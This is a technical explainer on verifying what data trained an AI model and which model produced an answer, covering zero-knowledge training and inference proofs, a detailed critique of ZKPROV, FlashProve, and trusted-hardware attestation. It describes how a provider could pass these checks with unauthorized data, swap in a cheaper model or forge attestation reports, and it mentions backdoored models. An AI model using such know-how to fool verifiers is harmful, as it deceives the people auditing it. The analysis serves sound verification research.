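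In this example, a small penalty would restore a single optimum near (1, 1). Deep networks are harder. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) explains that a network with more weights than values to fit typically has a continuous surface of perfect solutions. With 10 million weights and 200,000 values, this surface would have 9.8 million dimensions. It is generally curved, so the loss isn't convex even very close to a solution. A small slope therefore doesn't identify one particular model or limit the distance to it.

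Models that fit the same training data can perform differently on new data. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) describes an image network that was trained first on CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels and then on the correct labels. It classified every training image correctly, but only 56.0% of the test images. The same network trained without the first phase reached 84.8%. A proof that the model fits the certified data could be produced for either network.

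When training also used altered copies of the images and a penalty on large weights, the gap narrowed to half a percentage point (94.2% against 94.7%). But a proof of a good fit wouldn't show whether the company had trained in this way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that the models close to the optimum, together known as the "Rashomon set", can differ greatly in their internal workings.

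### Directional sharpness

In June 2026, Tan and colleagues proposed a test for deep networks that measures how stable the solution is. The losses w² and 100w² both have their minimum at 0, but moving the weight w from 0 to 0.1 raises the first by 0.01 and the second by 1. The first minimum is called *flat* and the second *sharp*. Networks in flat regions tend to perform better on new data than those in sharp ones.

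The test runs a few extra training steps on the finished model:

1. A public seed selects a small batch of records from the committed dataset.
2. The program computes s, the length of the gradient on that batch times a fixed number, and records r = s²/loss.
3. It moves the weights one step with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that steers towards flat regions.
4. After five or ten repetitions, it calculates the standard deviation of ln r.

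This standard deviation is the directional sharpness. If the values of r were 1, 1.1 and 0.9, it would be 0.08, and if they were 1, 10 and 0.1, it would be 1.9. The company proves that the directional sharpness for its committed model and data is no higher than a threshold.

The small batches matter because gradients can cancel out in large ones. If two records have gradients of +3 and −3, their average is 0 and the model looks stable, but a batch with only one of them has a gradient of length 3.

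Across 1,152 image models, directional sharpness had a rank correlation of up to 0.90 with the gap between test loss and training loss. Older sharpness measures reached about 0.6. Tan and colleagues also compared 13 pairs of models, one sound and one faulty, that looked equally accurate to the verifier. The faults included wrong labels and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The faulty model's directional sharpness was 3 to 63 times that of the sound one.

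These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the test is sound against a company that designs its model to pass. The accompanying theorem shows that a stable minimum keeps the expected sharpness bounded, not that every model with a low score is good. To choose a threshold, the clinic also needs models of known quality for the same kind of task. The seed should stay unknown until the company has committed to its weights, because otherwise the company could tune them to the chosen batches.

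Tan and colleagues assume that the dataset is authenticated, and the regulator's certificate could provide this authentication. The clinic would check the signature on c_D, and the company would prove that the batches come from the dataset behind c_D. Without an authenticated dataset, a company with a backdoored model could look for data on which the model scores well.

The test uses five batches of eight, so at most 40 records. With a Merkle tree, the company would need about 760 hashes to prove that these records belong to c_D. Proving the test for VGG-11 would take an estimated 89 minutes, compared with 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years, for a full training run of 150 passes. Both estimates are extrapolated from Kaizen's published times.

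### A loss on texts the auditor chooses

*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, leaves the training data out of the statement being proved. The auditor first fixes a loss function and a range of acceptable values, and the company then commits to its weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that commitment, so the company cannot train the model on them and pass off the result as general ability. The company then runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights produce the loss it reports.

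The usual loss measures how little probability the model gave to the tokens that came next in the text. If the model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.25 = 2.08. In earlier research that the paper cites, further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, a drop an auditor could easily detect. With other loss functions, the auditor can compare two groups of texts to test fairness, or look for signs that the model has memorized a particular text.

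For a text of 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second, and proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 megabytes. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the company does this only once per model.

These times are sums of benchmarks for a language model's main operations, run on artificial inputs, so they don't come from a complete proof for a real model. Each time also covers only one short text. At 50 seconds each, 100 texts would take about 1.4 hours.

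Despite its name, the method isn't a zkPoT in the sense used here. It is closer to a proof of inference that includes a score. The proof doesn't involve D or c_D, so it can't be linked to the regulator's signature. A company could train on stolen medical records, or download somebody else's model, and pass if the loss was low enough. The paper warns against reading its certificate as a guarantee of provenance.

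### Could a model trained on other data pass?

| Proof | Uses c_D | Could a model trained on other data pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Every training step, with exact arithmetic | Yes | Only with exactly the weights that the certified data produce |
| Distance from the optimum | Yes | Yes, if its weights are within ε of the certified data's optimum |
| Directional sharpness | Yes | Yes, if it is stable enough on the certified data |
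| *zkLLMPoT* | No | Yes, if it does well on the auditor's texts |

A step-by-step proof is easier to forge if it tolerates small errors. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes how a model owner can replace a batch containing a certain record with one that lacks it and still get nearly the same weights. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that such substitutes are extremely rare in ordinary data, so a forger needs very unusual records. The company in the running example would also have to find them among the records the regulator has already signed.

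The distance proof ties the model's behaviour to the certified records, but the model can still come from different data. In the example with three records, the dataset (1, 4), (2, 2), (2, 4) also gives 10w − 16, so its best weight is 1.6 too. A company that trained on those records would pass, and the clinic would get the same predictions as if the company had used the certified ones. Medical accuracy would be unaffected, but if the other patients never agreed to the use of their data, the company has used it without permission, and the proof doesn't reveal this.

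Directional sharpness links a model to its training data less strongly. In the tests with wrong labels and backdoors, the faulty models had trained on altered data and the program scored them on the clean originals, so the measure can expose some kinds of bad substitute data. It is much less sensitive to whether the model was trained on a given record. When Tan and colleagues used it to tell 1,000 training images from 1,000 unseen ones, it was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on good records from another hospital might therefore also pass.

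## ZKPROV: tying a language model to signed dataset metadata

Unlike most of the proofs described so far, which start from a dataset commitment and leave certification to someone else, ZKPROV (by Namazi and colleagues) starts from the certificate. It is meant for language models whose users want evidence about each answer. In one example, a medical professional asks about the life expectancy of breast cancer patients at a certain hospital between 1985 and 2025, and the answer has to come from that hospital's clinical data, not from public sources.

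Namazi and colleagues posted the paper on 26 June 2025 and later revised it. The protocol, theorems and measurements discussed here are from the June version.

Suppose the company also fine-tunes a medical chatbot on the certified records, and the clinic wants to ask it questions.

### Signed metadata and committed weights

The regulator prepares each dataset in three steps:

1. It arranges the records in a Reckle tree, a variant of the Merkle tree designed for updating many membership proofs at once. The root serves as c_D.
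2. It combines c_D with attributes such as "cancer", "female" and "age 65+", and with an administrative identifier. Together these form the metadata m.
3. It signs m with a BLS signature σ and sends the company the records, the tree, the metadata and the signature.

The company checks the signature and fine-tunes a base model on the records. If there are several certified datasets, it fine-tunes a separate model on each. It then subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned weights. Suppose one layer of the base model has the weights 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.53, −0.21 and 0.14. The weight change ΔW is (0.03, −0.01, 0.04), or (3, −1, 4) when scaled by 100.

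The company commits separately to m, σ, the base weights W₀ and ΔW, using hiding KZG commitments. These keep the metadata and signature secret, so the clinic learns only that the regulator signed *some* dataset, and the signature must be checked inside the proof.

### A fingerprint of the weight change

For each layer, the company derives a challenge vector v, a list of random-looking numbers with one entry per weight. Leaving out some fixed labels, the formulas are

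seed = PRF(r_σ, r_m)
v = Hash(seed, layer number),

where r_σ and r_m are the random strings in the commitments to σ and m. PRF stands for pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the secret input.

The company then multiplies each entry of ΔW by the matching entry of v and adds up the products. The result is the layer's binding value B. With v = (4, 7, 2), it is

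B = 3·4 + (−1)·7 + 4·2 = 13.

The company commits to the binding values of all the layers too.

If v is random and the company can't predict it when committing to ΔW, B works as a fingerprint of ΔW. In the field that Namazi and colleagues use, two different weight changes would have the same B with a probability of about 1 in 10⁷⁶. Cryptographers often use such fingerprints to compare two long lists by comparing one number from each. ZKPROV has only one list, because nobody works out which weight change the certified records should have produced, so there is no second fingerprint to compare with 13.

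### Four proofs for one answer

When the clinic asks a question, a retrieval function compares its topic with the attributes of the datasets and picks the closest match, or none if no dataset is close enough. The model fine-tuned on that dataset writes the answer. The company then computes a query transcript,

τ = Hash(c_m, question, answer),

where c_m is the commitment to the metadata, and sends the answer with proofs of four statements:

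1. *Signature*: σ is the regulator's valid signature on m.
2. *Binding values*: for each layer, v follows from the random strings, and B is the inner product of ΔW and v.
3. *Weight difference*: for each layer, ΔW = W − W₀, where W stands for the fine-tuned weights.
4. *Query transcript*: τ is the hash of c_m, the question and the answer, and the company can open c_m.

The second and third statements cover every layer, which would mean 32 separate checks each for a model with 32 layers. HyperNova, the proof system in the design, folds them together. Suppose that d₁ and d₂ are the errors in the equations for two layers, so both should be 0. The company can show that d₁ + z·d₂ = 0 for a random z, which is almost impossible if either isn't 0. It then folds the next layer into the result, and continues until a single claim is left. (Equations that contain products need some extra work at each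 fold.)

The clinic accepts the answer if all four proofs are valid.

### Passing with other data

Now suppose the company fine-tunes on the data broker's records, and the same three weights change by (−2, 5, 1). It commits to this ΔW and computes B = −8 + 35 + 2 = 29. The regulator's signature on the metadata is still genuine. The binding value is the correct inner product, and ΔW is the correct difference between the new and old weights. The transcript doesn't involve the weights. All four statements are true, so the company can prove them without breaking any cryptography.

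It could even skip the fine-tuning:

| | Certified records | Broker's data | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔW | (3, −1, 4) | (−2, 5, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| B for v = (4, 7, 2) | 13 | 29 | 0 |
| Signature on m | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| ΔW = W − W₀ | True | True | True |
| Clinic's decision | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The clinic can't see the zeros in the last column because the commitments hide them. The company needs only the signed metadata, not the patients' records, because none of the proofs opens c_D or looks up a record in the tree.

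An accepted proof therefore shows that the company holds a genuine certificate and has committed to a base model and a weight change. This covers clauses 2 and 4 of the full statement. It does not cover clause 1, because the company never shows that it can open c_D, or clause 3, because nothing connects the weights to any data.

Namazi and colleagues claim much more, including a statistical guarantee that the model couldn't have reached its state without exposure to the claimed training data. They also write that the proof must show that ΔW is consistent with a model derived from W₀ and the dataset. But the relation in their algorithm is only the subtraction, which every set of weights satisfies for some ΔW. They can't close this gap by assuming honest training, because their threat model expressly includes a provider that trains on unauthorized data while claiming to use certified data.

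By contrast, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proves that the fine-tuning updates were computed from a committed dataset. Under that scheme, the broker's records could affect the weights only if they passed as records in that dataset.

### Who picks the challenge vector

The fingerprint also has a weakness, because the company draws r_σ and r_m itself and can compute v before it commits to ΔW. Knowing that v = (4, 7, 2), it can look for other weight changes with the same binding value, such as (5, −1, 0), since 20 − 7 + 0 is also 13. The probability of 1 in 10⁷⁶ applies only if the company fixes the weights before it can compute v.

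The paper argues that only someone with valid commitments to signed metadata can compute the vectors. However, the seed formula contains only two random strings that anyone could draw, not the metadata or the signature. The security proof uses a different formula, which derives the vector from a hash of commitments. Neither formula includes the commitment to ΔW. Adding it would be easy and would force the company to fix the weights before it learns v, but the company could still train on the broker's data and then commit to those weights.

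Clause 3 requires the clinic to know the starting weights, but the commitment to W₀ is also hiding, so the clinic doesn't know them unless the company opens it. If the base model is public, opening the commitment would reveal nothing secret.

The clinic also has to trust that the dataset is relevant. None of the four proofs covers the retrieval function, and the attributes are hidden, so the company could answer a question about heart failure with a certificate for skin photographs. The company could fix this by revealing the attributes, or by proving in zero knowledge that they include "cardiology".

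### What the security theorem counts as a forgery

Namazi and colleagues do prove a soundness theorem, so it may seem odd that a dishonest company can pass so easily. The explanation lies in the definition of cheating. In their soundness experiment, an attacker can ask for signatures on metadata of its choice and then has to produce a proof. The attacker wins only if

1. the verifier accepts the proof, and
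2. the proof contains a signature on metadata that the authority never signed.

A company that trains on the broker's data uses metadata that the regulator signed, so the second condition fails and the experiment doesn't count this as a forgery.

The theorem bounds an attacker's chance of winning by the sum of several tiny probabilities, namely those of forging a BLS signature, opening a KZG commitment in two ways, finding a hash collision and breaking HyperNova, plus N·d/|F|. N is the number of layers, d the number of weights per layer and |F| the size of the field. For 32 layers of 250 million weights each, the last term is about 3 in 10⁶⁷. The theorem may well be correct, but it concerns forged certificates.

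The proof sketch goes further than the definition and covers four kinds of forgery: unsigned metadata, a wrong binding value, a wrong weight difference and a wrong transcript. It doesn't cover correct values computed from the wrong model.

The paper calls the property the clinic needs *dataset exposure binding*. It means that a valid proof naming an authorized dataset implies that the model's state was derived under the influence of that dataset. The main theorem lists this property alongside soundness and privacy, but the paper doesn't define "influence" or give a separate experiment for the property. The paper derives the property from its soundness and privacy theorems, neither of which covers how the weights depend on the data.

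A suitable definition would also let the attacker win if the verifier accepts but W wasn't produced by fine-tuning W₀ on the dataset behind c_D with the agreed settings. The company with the broker's data would then win almost every time. A definition based only on influence would be weaker, even if it were precise, because the certified records can influence a model that has also learned from many other sources.

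### Adding a proof of training

Namazi and colleagues suggest combining ZKPROV with Kaizen, the training proof for deep networks, and TeleSparse, which proves that a model computed an answer correctly. In this combination, ZKPROV would prove the provenance of the data.

This could work, but Kaizen would then do the job that ZKPROV claims to do on its own. The binding values would be unnecessary, because a training proof already determines the final weights. ZKPROV would contribute the hidden certificate. The company would also have to prove that the c_D in the secret metadata is the one used in the training proof, and that the final weights equal W₀ + ΔW. The second proof takes little work, because adding the KZG commitments to W₀ and ΔW gives a commitment to their sum.

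Proving each training step requires the computation that ZKPROV was designed to avoid. This might still be practical for the small fine-tuning run in the paper, which made three passes over 800 examples in batches of 8, for a total of 300 steps. At the 16.8 seconds per step that *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports, the proof would take about 84 minutes. But that per-step figure comes from an unnamed base model, and that system would need a tighter error tolerance for the result to mean much.

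The directional sharpness test would also bring the records into the proof, with far less computation, but it ties the model to them only loosely.

For the question about life expectancy, the company may not need a language model. It could calculate the figure from the committed records and prove the calculation, much as a customer in the smart-meter example proves an electricity bill. The clinic would then know that the number came from the signed data. A proof about training wouldn't guarantee this, because a model trained on the right records can still output a wrong number.

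### Measured times

Namazi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on PubMedQA, a set of about 1,000 biomedical questions, each with background passages, a long answer and a yes-or-no verdict. They used 800 questions for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. They ran the experiments on a MacBook Air with 16 gigabytes of memory and used Nova, the predecessor of HyperNova.

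| Test | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dataset, 8 layers | 843 ms | 428 ms |
| 1 dataset, 16 layers | 1,129 ms | 727 ms |
| 1 dataset, 32 layers | 1,450 ms | 1,055 ms |
| 2 datasets, 8 layers | 1,129 ms | 727 ms |
| 3 datasets, 8 layers | 1,450 ms | 1,055 ms |

These times would be fast enough for a chatbot, but they may be unreliable. Two datasets with 8 layers took exactly as long as one dataset with 16 layers, and three took exactly as long as one with 32 layers, to the hundredth of a millisecond. Such matches are very unlikely to be chance, so at least one set of results is probably a copying error. The paper's comparison with other systems also gives 122 seconds for proving and 1.5 seconds for checking, without explaining why proving took so much longer there.

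The amount of work needed for the proof is also unclear. In the tests with several datasets, each dataset came with 800,000 parameters, about 0.01% of the full model. The paper reports roughly 10,000 constraints (the equations that the proof system checks) for one dataset. But an inner product of 800,000 secret weights with a secret vector normally takes 800,000 multiplications, each with its own constraint, and the paper doesn't explain how 10,000 could be enough.

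The growth in checking time doesn't match the design either. The clinic's work on the folded proof should stay constant however many layers the model has, but the total checking time was about 2.5 times as long with 32 layers as with 8.

The comparison lists 620 seconds of proving for zkLLM, 119.5 for ZEN and 88.3 for zkCNN. These systems prove that a network calculated its output correctly, which is a different and much larger task than proving ZKPROV's four statements. The paper says the figures aren't directly comparable. All the reported experiments measure time, and none tests whether a model trained on other data could be accepted.

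### Hashing an answer doesn't show who wrote it

Even a perfect training proof would show only that a certain model exists, so the clinic would still have to find out whether that model generated the answer on its screen.

Suppose the clinic asks whether a patient with heart failure should take ibuprofen. The fine-tuned model would answer "no", but the company sends the question to a cheaper model, which answers "yes". The company then computes τ = Hash(c_m, question, "yes") and proves that it did so correctly. The proof is valid because it only concerns the hash. In ZKPROV, the clinic even recomputes τ itself, because it knows all three inputs.

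The transcript protects against replaying an old proof, because τ would no longer match if someone copied the proof and attached it to a different answer. It does not protect against a company that supplies the wrong answer from the start.

The other three proofs don't contain the question, the answer or τ, so the company could produce them once for each model and send the same ones with every answer. Adding the commitment to ΔW to the hash wouldn't help much, because a hash fixes its inputs without showing that one was computed from another.

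### Proof of inference

A proof of inference shows the missing calculation. The company proves that it knows weights W and a random string r_W such that

c_W = Commit(W; r_W) and answer = Model(W, question).

For the model with a single weight, this is one equation. If the committed weight is 0.67 and a patient's value is x = 2.00, the score is 67 × 200 / 100 = 134, which stands for 1.34. The company can't return 1.20, because only 134 satisfies the equation.

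For a language model, the equations cover the whole forward pass, including every matrix multiplication and softmax. They are the same kind of equations as in a training proof, but without the backward pass and the update. The last layer gives every candidate for the next token a score. If the model always picks the token with the highest score, the proof shows that no other token scored higher. If it picks tokens at random according to their scores, the company has to commit to a seed in advance, as for training.

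A model generates an answer one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. Checking the answer is easier, since a single pass over the question and the finished answer gives the scores at every position, and the proof can compare each token with those scores.

Proofs of inference guard against providers secretly using smaller models to cut costs, which Qu, Sun and colleagues point out may happen in *zkGPT*. Third parties may also be to blame. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes the AI company Anthropic on routing services that substitute another model and attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the user. An answer can be well written even if either has happened. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) present a system that covers the whole calculation of a language model and whose proofs take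 1 to 3.7 seconds to check.

### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves inference for a far larger model than the ones in the training proofs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes, and this commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A user downloads the 6.5-megabyte commitment and then receives one proof with each answer.

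The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. The prover loads the weights in segments, so it can run on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and about 290 gigabytes of system memory.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
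| Checking on 24 processor threads | About 17 s |
| Checking on one thread | About 21 s |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | 72 times overall, 94 times at the heaviest load |

FlashProve proves 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. An earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to do this for the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Attestable, a company that hasn't published its code, reports 53 to 77 tokens per second for a different model. Enter.co's *FlashProve* credits the improvements to Anthropic's own model, Claude, which found new ways to apply tools from the cryptographic literature.

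The overhead is the proving time relative to the time vLLM, a common program for running language models, takes to process a prompt. Generating an answer token by token usually takes more GPU time than processing a prompt of the same length, so the overhead would probably be lower for a complete chatbot service.

A company that answered a million 1,024-token requests a day would need about 108 H100s for the proofs alone. But it doesn't have to prove every answer. The clinic could collect the answers first and then choose some at random for the company to prove. If the company had used a cheaper model for 5% of the answers, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those.

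### Exact answers and ordinary chatbots

FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token. Commercial chatbots normally use floating-point arithmetic and some randomness. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, describes a test in which none of 192 stored answers from ordinary floating-point inference matched the whole-number version at every position.

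Even if each token had a 99% chance of matching, an answer of 500 tokens would match throughout less than 1% of the time. Because the answers differ, a company can't keep its existing service and add proofs afterwards. It has to give users the whole-number model's answers.

FlashProve also has a more lenient option that allows tokens other than the highest-scoring one, which weakens the guarantee. If the committed model assigns "yes" and "no" almost equal probability, a lenient check might accept either, even though the answer to the clinic's question about ibuprofen depends entirely on that word.

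The main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, which on its own would leave the rest of the answer open to tampering. However, Ticong reports that checking every token made no measurable difference to speed, which fits with one pass giving the scores at all positions.

Other limits are more practical. A question and its answer can total at most 1,024 tokens, too few for many patient files. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models and doesn't hide their architecture. Infobae adds that the time it takes to produce a proof could leak information about the weights. The code is public, but Anthropic doesn't maintain it and hasn't announced plans to use it in its commercial services.

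FlashProve's security argument is much more thorough than ZKPROV's. FlashProve uses the proof assistant Lean to prove that its protocol is complete, sound and zero knowledge. It also includes a slow verifier written in Lean, which is proven to accept only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The fast verifier for everyday use is written in C++ and has no such guarantee, though both verifiers gave the same result on every test proof.

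A person still has to check what the theorem covers. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system, and that comparing them means reading the Lean statements by hand. ZKPROV shows why this matters, since Lean could confirm a correct proof of its soundness theorem even though the theorem doesn't cover models trained on other data.

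### Joining the proofs together

FlashProve's commitment fixes the weights but contains no information about where they came from. To trace an answer back to the certified records, the clinic would need four links:

1. the regulator's signature on c_D;
2. a training proof that leads from c_D to c_W;
3. a proof that the weights used for answering are the ones in c_W;
4. a proof of inference that leads from those weights and the question to the answer.

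The third link is easy to overlook. A company usually trains a model with fairly precise numbers and then rounds the weights to save memory. The tested version of Llama 4 Maverick stores them in 4 bits, which allows only 16 values per number. The rounded weights have a different commitment, so the company has to prove that it rounded each one according to an agreed rule. It needs to do this only once per model, but the proof is still large for 400 billion weights. Alternatively, the regulator could test the rounded model directly and approve its commitment. A proof of inference would then show that the clinic is getting an approved model, a use Enter.co mentions, but it wouldn't show what data the model was trained on.

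The second and fourth links can't yet be combined at this scale. FlashProve needs a mixture-of-experts model, while Kaizen has been demonstrated on a small image network, and the proposed design for proving frontier pre-training doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models. The prospects are better for the heart-failure model. If it is a logistic regression, proving one pass of training takes about an hour, and each risk score needs only about a thousand multiplications and one application of the simplified logistic curve.

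## Trusted hardware and repeated training as alternatives

Proving every training step takes too long for large models, and faster proofs show less about which data the company used. If the clinic is willing to trust a protected processor or an inspector, it can get evidence for clause 3 with far less computation. The processor can sign a report on the training run, or the inspector can repeat part of it.

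### Attestation

Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of memory that the rest of the computer can't read or change. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine this way, including its operating system. The hardware hashes the software before starting it and can later sign a report containing this hash, a process called *attestation*.

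For a training run, the report also contains hashes of the dataset, the settings and the finished weights. The clinic checks the signature and compares the software's hash with that of a training program it knows. If both checks pass, the clinic concludes that this program read that dataset and produced those weights.

The report contains no evidence about the calculation itself, so anyone with the signing key could sign any combination of hashes. The clinic has to trust that the chip maker designed the processor correctly and kept its keys safe, and that nobody has tampered with the machine. Somebody also has to read the training program, because the hardware will also sign the hash of a program written to cheat.

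*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presented AICert, an early prototype that used a security chip found in most servers to link the inputs of a fine-tuning run to the resulting weights. AICert didn't cover training from scratch, and no third party had audited it.

### PAL*M step by step

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, apply attestation to language models, using Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU that has a protected mode of its own. In the running example, a training run would work like this:

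1. The company starts a protected virtual machine, and the processor hashes its software.
2. The company's ordinary software receives a request with the task, the inputs and a challenge, such as a fresh random number, and saves them to disk.
3. The protected software loads and hashes the inputs. It also obtains a signed statement that the GPU is genuine and in protected mode.
4. It trains the model and hashes the weights.
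5. The processor combines these hashes, the challenge and the hash of the software into a report, and adds a code that only its own secret key can produce.
6. A separate protected program, the quoting enclave, checks this code and signs the report.
7. The clinic checks the signature, the challenge, the software and the GPU, and then compares the dataset's hash with a reference value from an authority.

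The challenge prevents the company from presenting an old report as new. The reference value in step 7 could come from the regulator's certificate, but the certificate contains c_D, a salted Merkle root, and PAL*M normally computes a different hash. The protected software could compute both hashes from the same records and attest that it did so. The system already does this for two other kinds of hash, taking 3.65 milliseconds per record, or about 12 minutes for 200,000 records.

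If a dataset fits into protected memory, the software needs to hash it only once, because the company can't alter it after loading. Larger datasets stay on the company's disk. If the software hashed them only at the start, the company could supply the certified records for hashing and then swap in the broker's data before training began.

The software therefore hashes each record when training reads it and combines the results in a multiset hash, which doesn't depend on the random order of reading. Each record's hash also includes its position in the dataset, so if the software requests record 7 and the disk returns record 12, the final hash is wrong. This takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record, or eight minutes for one pass over 200,000 records.

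| Task | Without PAL*M | With PAL*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters), data in memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.01% |
| The same, data on disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, data in memory | 268.30 min | 268.81 min | 0.2% |
| The same, data on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.4% |
| Preparing 1% of a book collection, data on disk | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |
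| Single-question test with Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Session of 50 questions with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |

The last column is calculated from the times. Chantasantitam and colleagues divide the extra time by the longer total, so their figure for the single-question test is only 66%, even though the test takes three times as long. The times in both columns were measured on protected machines, so they don't include any slowdown from the protection.

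The system can also attest that the company rounded the weights correctly and that the rounded model produced a given answer. This would cover the steps from c_D to the answer on the clinic's screen that zero-knowledge proofs can't yet connect for large models. The prototype uses a single GPU with 94 gigabytes of memory, and training across many machines remains future work.

### Signed data on the GPU

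*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) checks signed data on the GPU, just after each batch arrives. Each data provider hashes its records, adds up the hashes and signs the sum. Each hash is a list of 32 numbers. Sentry adds the lists entry by entry and keeps only the lowest 16 bits of each total. With lists of two numbers and totals that wrap around to 0 at 16, the hashes (5, 9), (12, 3) and (8, 14) add up to (9, 10) in any order, so shuffling the records doesn't change the sum. If a batch mixes records from several providers, Sentry keeps a separate sum for each provider.

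On CIFAR-10, with batches of 32 images, these checks took up 13% of the time needed to load and prepare the data, compared with 41% when the CPU did the hashing. Increasing the number of providers from one to 128 made the checks only 15% slower. However, Sentry can compare a sum with the provider's signature only after the last batch, when the model has already trained on any altered records. If the two didn't match, the company would have to discard that pass.

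Sentry protects an honest company from a hacked download site or a tampered disk. It doesn't protect the clinic from a dishonest company, which could run the checks on the certified records and then train on others. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user is honest but suggest that a protected GPU could relax this assumption, in which case the clinic would again have to trust the hardware.

### Attacks on protected processors

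Cloud customers use protected processors mainly to keep the cloud provider away from their data. In the running example, the company is the suspect, and it may own the machine.

This makes recent physical attacks particularly relevant. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which extract secrets through a device fitted between a computer's memory modules and their slots. Both exploit a weakness that would require changes to the processor hardware to fix. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues used another such device to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX, the platform PAL*M uses (*DDRop*). According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the device costs less than $200 and no simple software patch is possible. Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't meant to withstand physical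 attacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, so their formal verification of the protocol doesn't cover them.

Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that let a malicious operator forge AMD's reports with software alone. AMD's advisory lists firmware updates.

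With a forged report, the company could train on the broker's data and still pass all the clinic's checks. A report from a server in the company's own building is therefore weak evidence of what the company trained on. The evidence is stronger if the server is in a guarded data centre that the company's staff can't enter. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organization running a machine endorse it, so the clinic has to trust that organization as well as the chip maker. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for hardware that reveals tampering, since perfect protection is unrealistic, and compares this approach to nuclear inspections. The regulator could, for example, seal the server before training and inspect the seal afterwards.

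Attestation is also weak at identifying *which* machine is running the software. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on research showing that an attacker can redirect a connection meant for a genuine protected machine to a compromised one. This matters little to a clinic that only reads a finished report, but the attacker might receive records that a hospital group sent straight to the protected machine.

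### Repeating part of the training

The regulator could also repeat the training itself. A logistic regression like the one Garg and colleagues tested trains in about a second, so the regulator could repeat the whole run and compare the weights. Repeating the full run for a large model would double the computing bill.

Choi and colleagues introduced the term Proof-of-Training-Data for methods that convince a verifier of which data produced a model, and proposed ways to check this without repeating the whole training run. The company hands over a transcript containing the data, the code, the settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier can start from one checkpoint, train on the records listed for the next segment and check whether the resulting weights are close to the next checkpoint.

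The random seed is a hash of all the records and a 32-bit number that the company chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the records. Changing one bit of one record gives a completely different order, so the company can't choose records to suit weights it already has. But it can still choose from about four billion seeds by changing the 32-bit number.

A memorization test shows which segments look suspicious. For a record d and weights W, the verifier calculates

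M(d, W) = average loss on held-out records − loss on d.

M is the average loss minus the loss on a record d, so if the average loss is 3.2 and the loss on d is 2.9, M is 0.3. Language models temporarily overfit to the data they were just trained on, so M rises when training reaches a record and then gradually falls. If a checkpoint shows no such rise for the records that the company claims to have used just before it, the company probably didn't train on them. Testing 1% of the records adds about 1.3% to the computation of the original training run, not counting any segments that the verifier repeats.

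In experiments on GPT-2, the checks exposed checkpoints that nobody had trained and transcripts stitched together from two runs. They could also detect when the company had left out 5% of a segment's records. They are much weaker against secret additions, because the memorization test can't look for records the verifier doesn't know about. Only repeating the training on the right segment would reveal them. Choi and colleagues concede that their method misses modest additions in a few segments and can't rule out a backdoor. Despite its name, Proof-of-Training-Data is a set of statistical tests and offers no mathematical guarantee.

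The verifier needs the records, the weights and the code, so it can't be the clinic. The regulator has already read the records, so it could repeat segments of the training and sign a statement that the model behind c_W came from the data behind c_D. As in Sun and Zhang's protocol, the clinic would check only this signature and would rely on the regulator for the training as well as the data. The company would have to show the regulator its weights and code, and the regulator would need hardware that can run the segments. Choi and colleagues suggest an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

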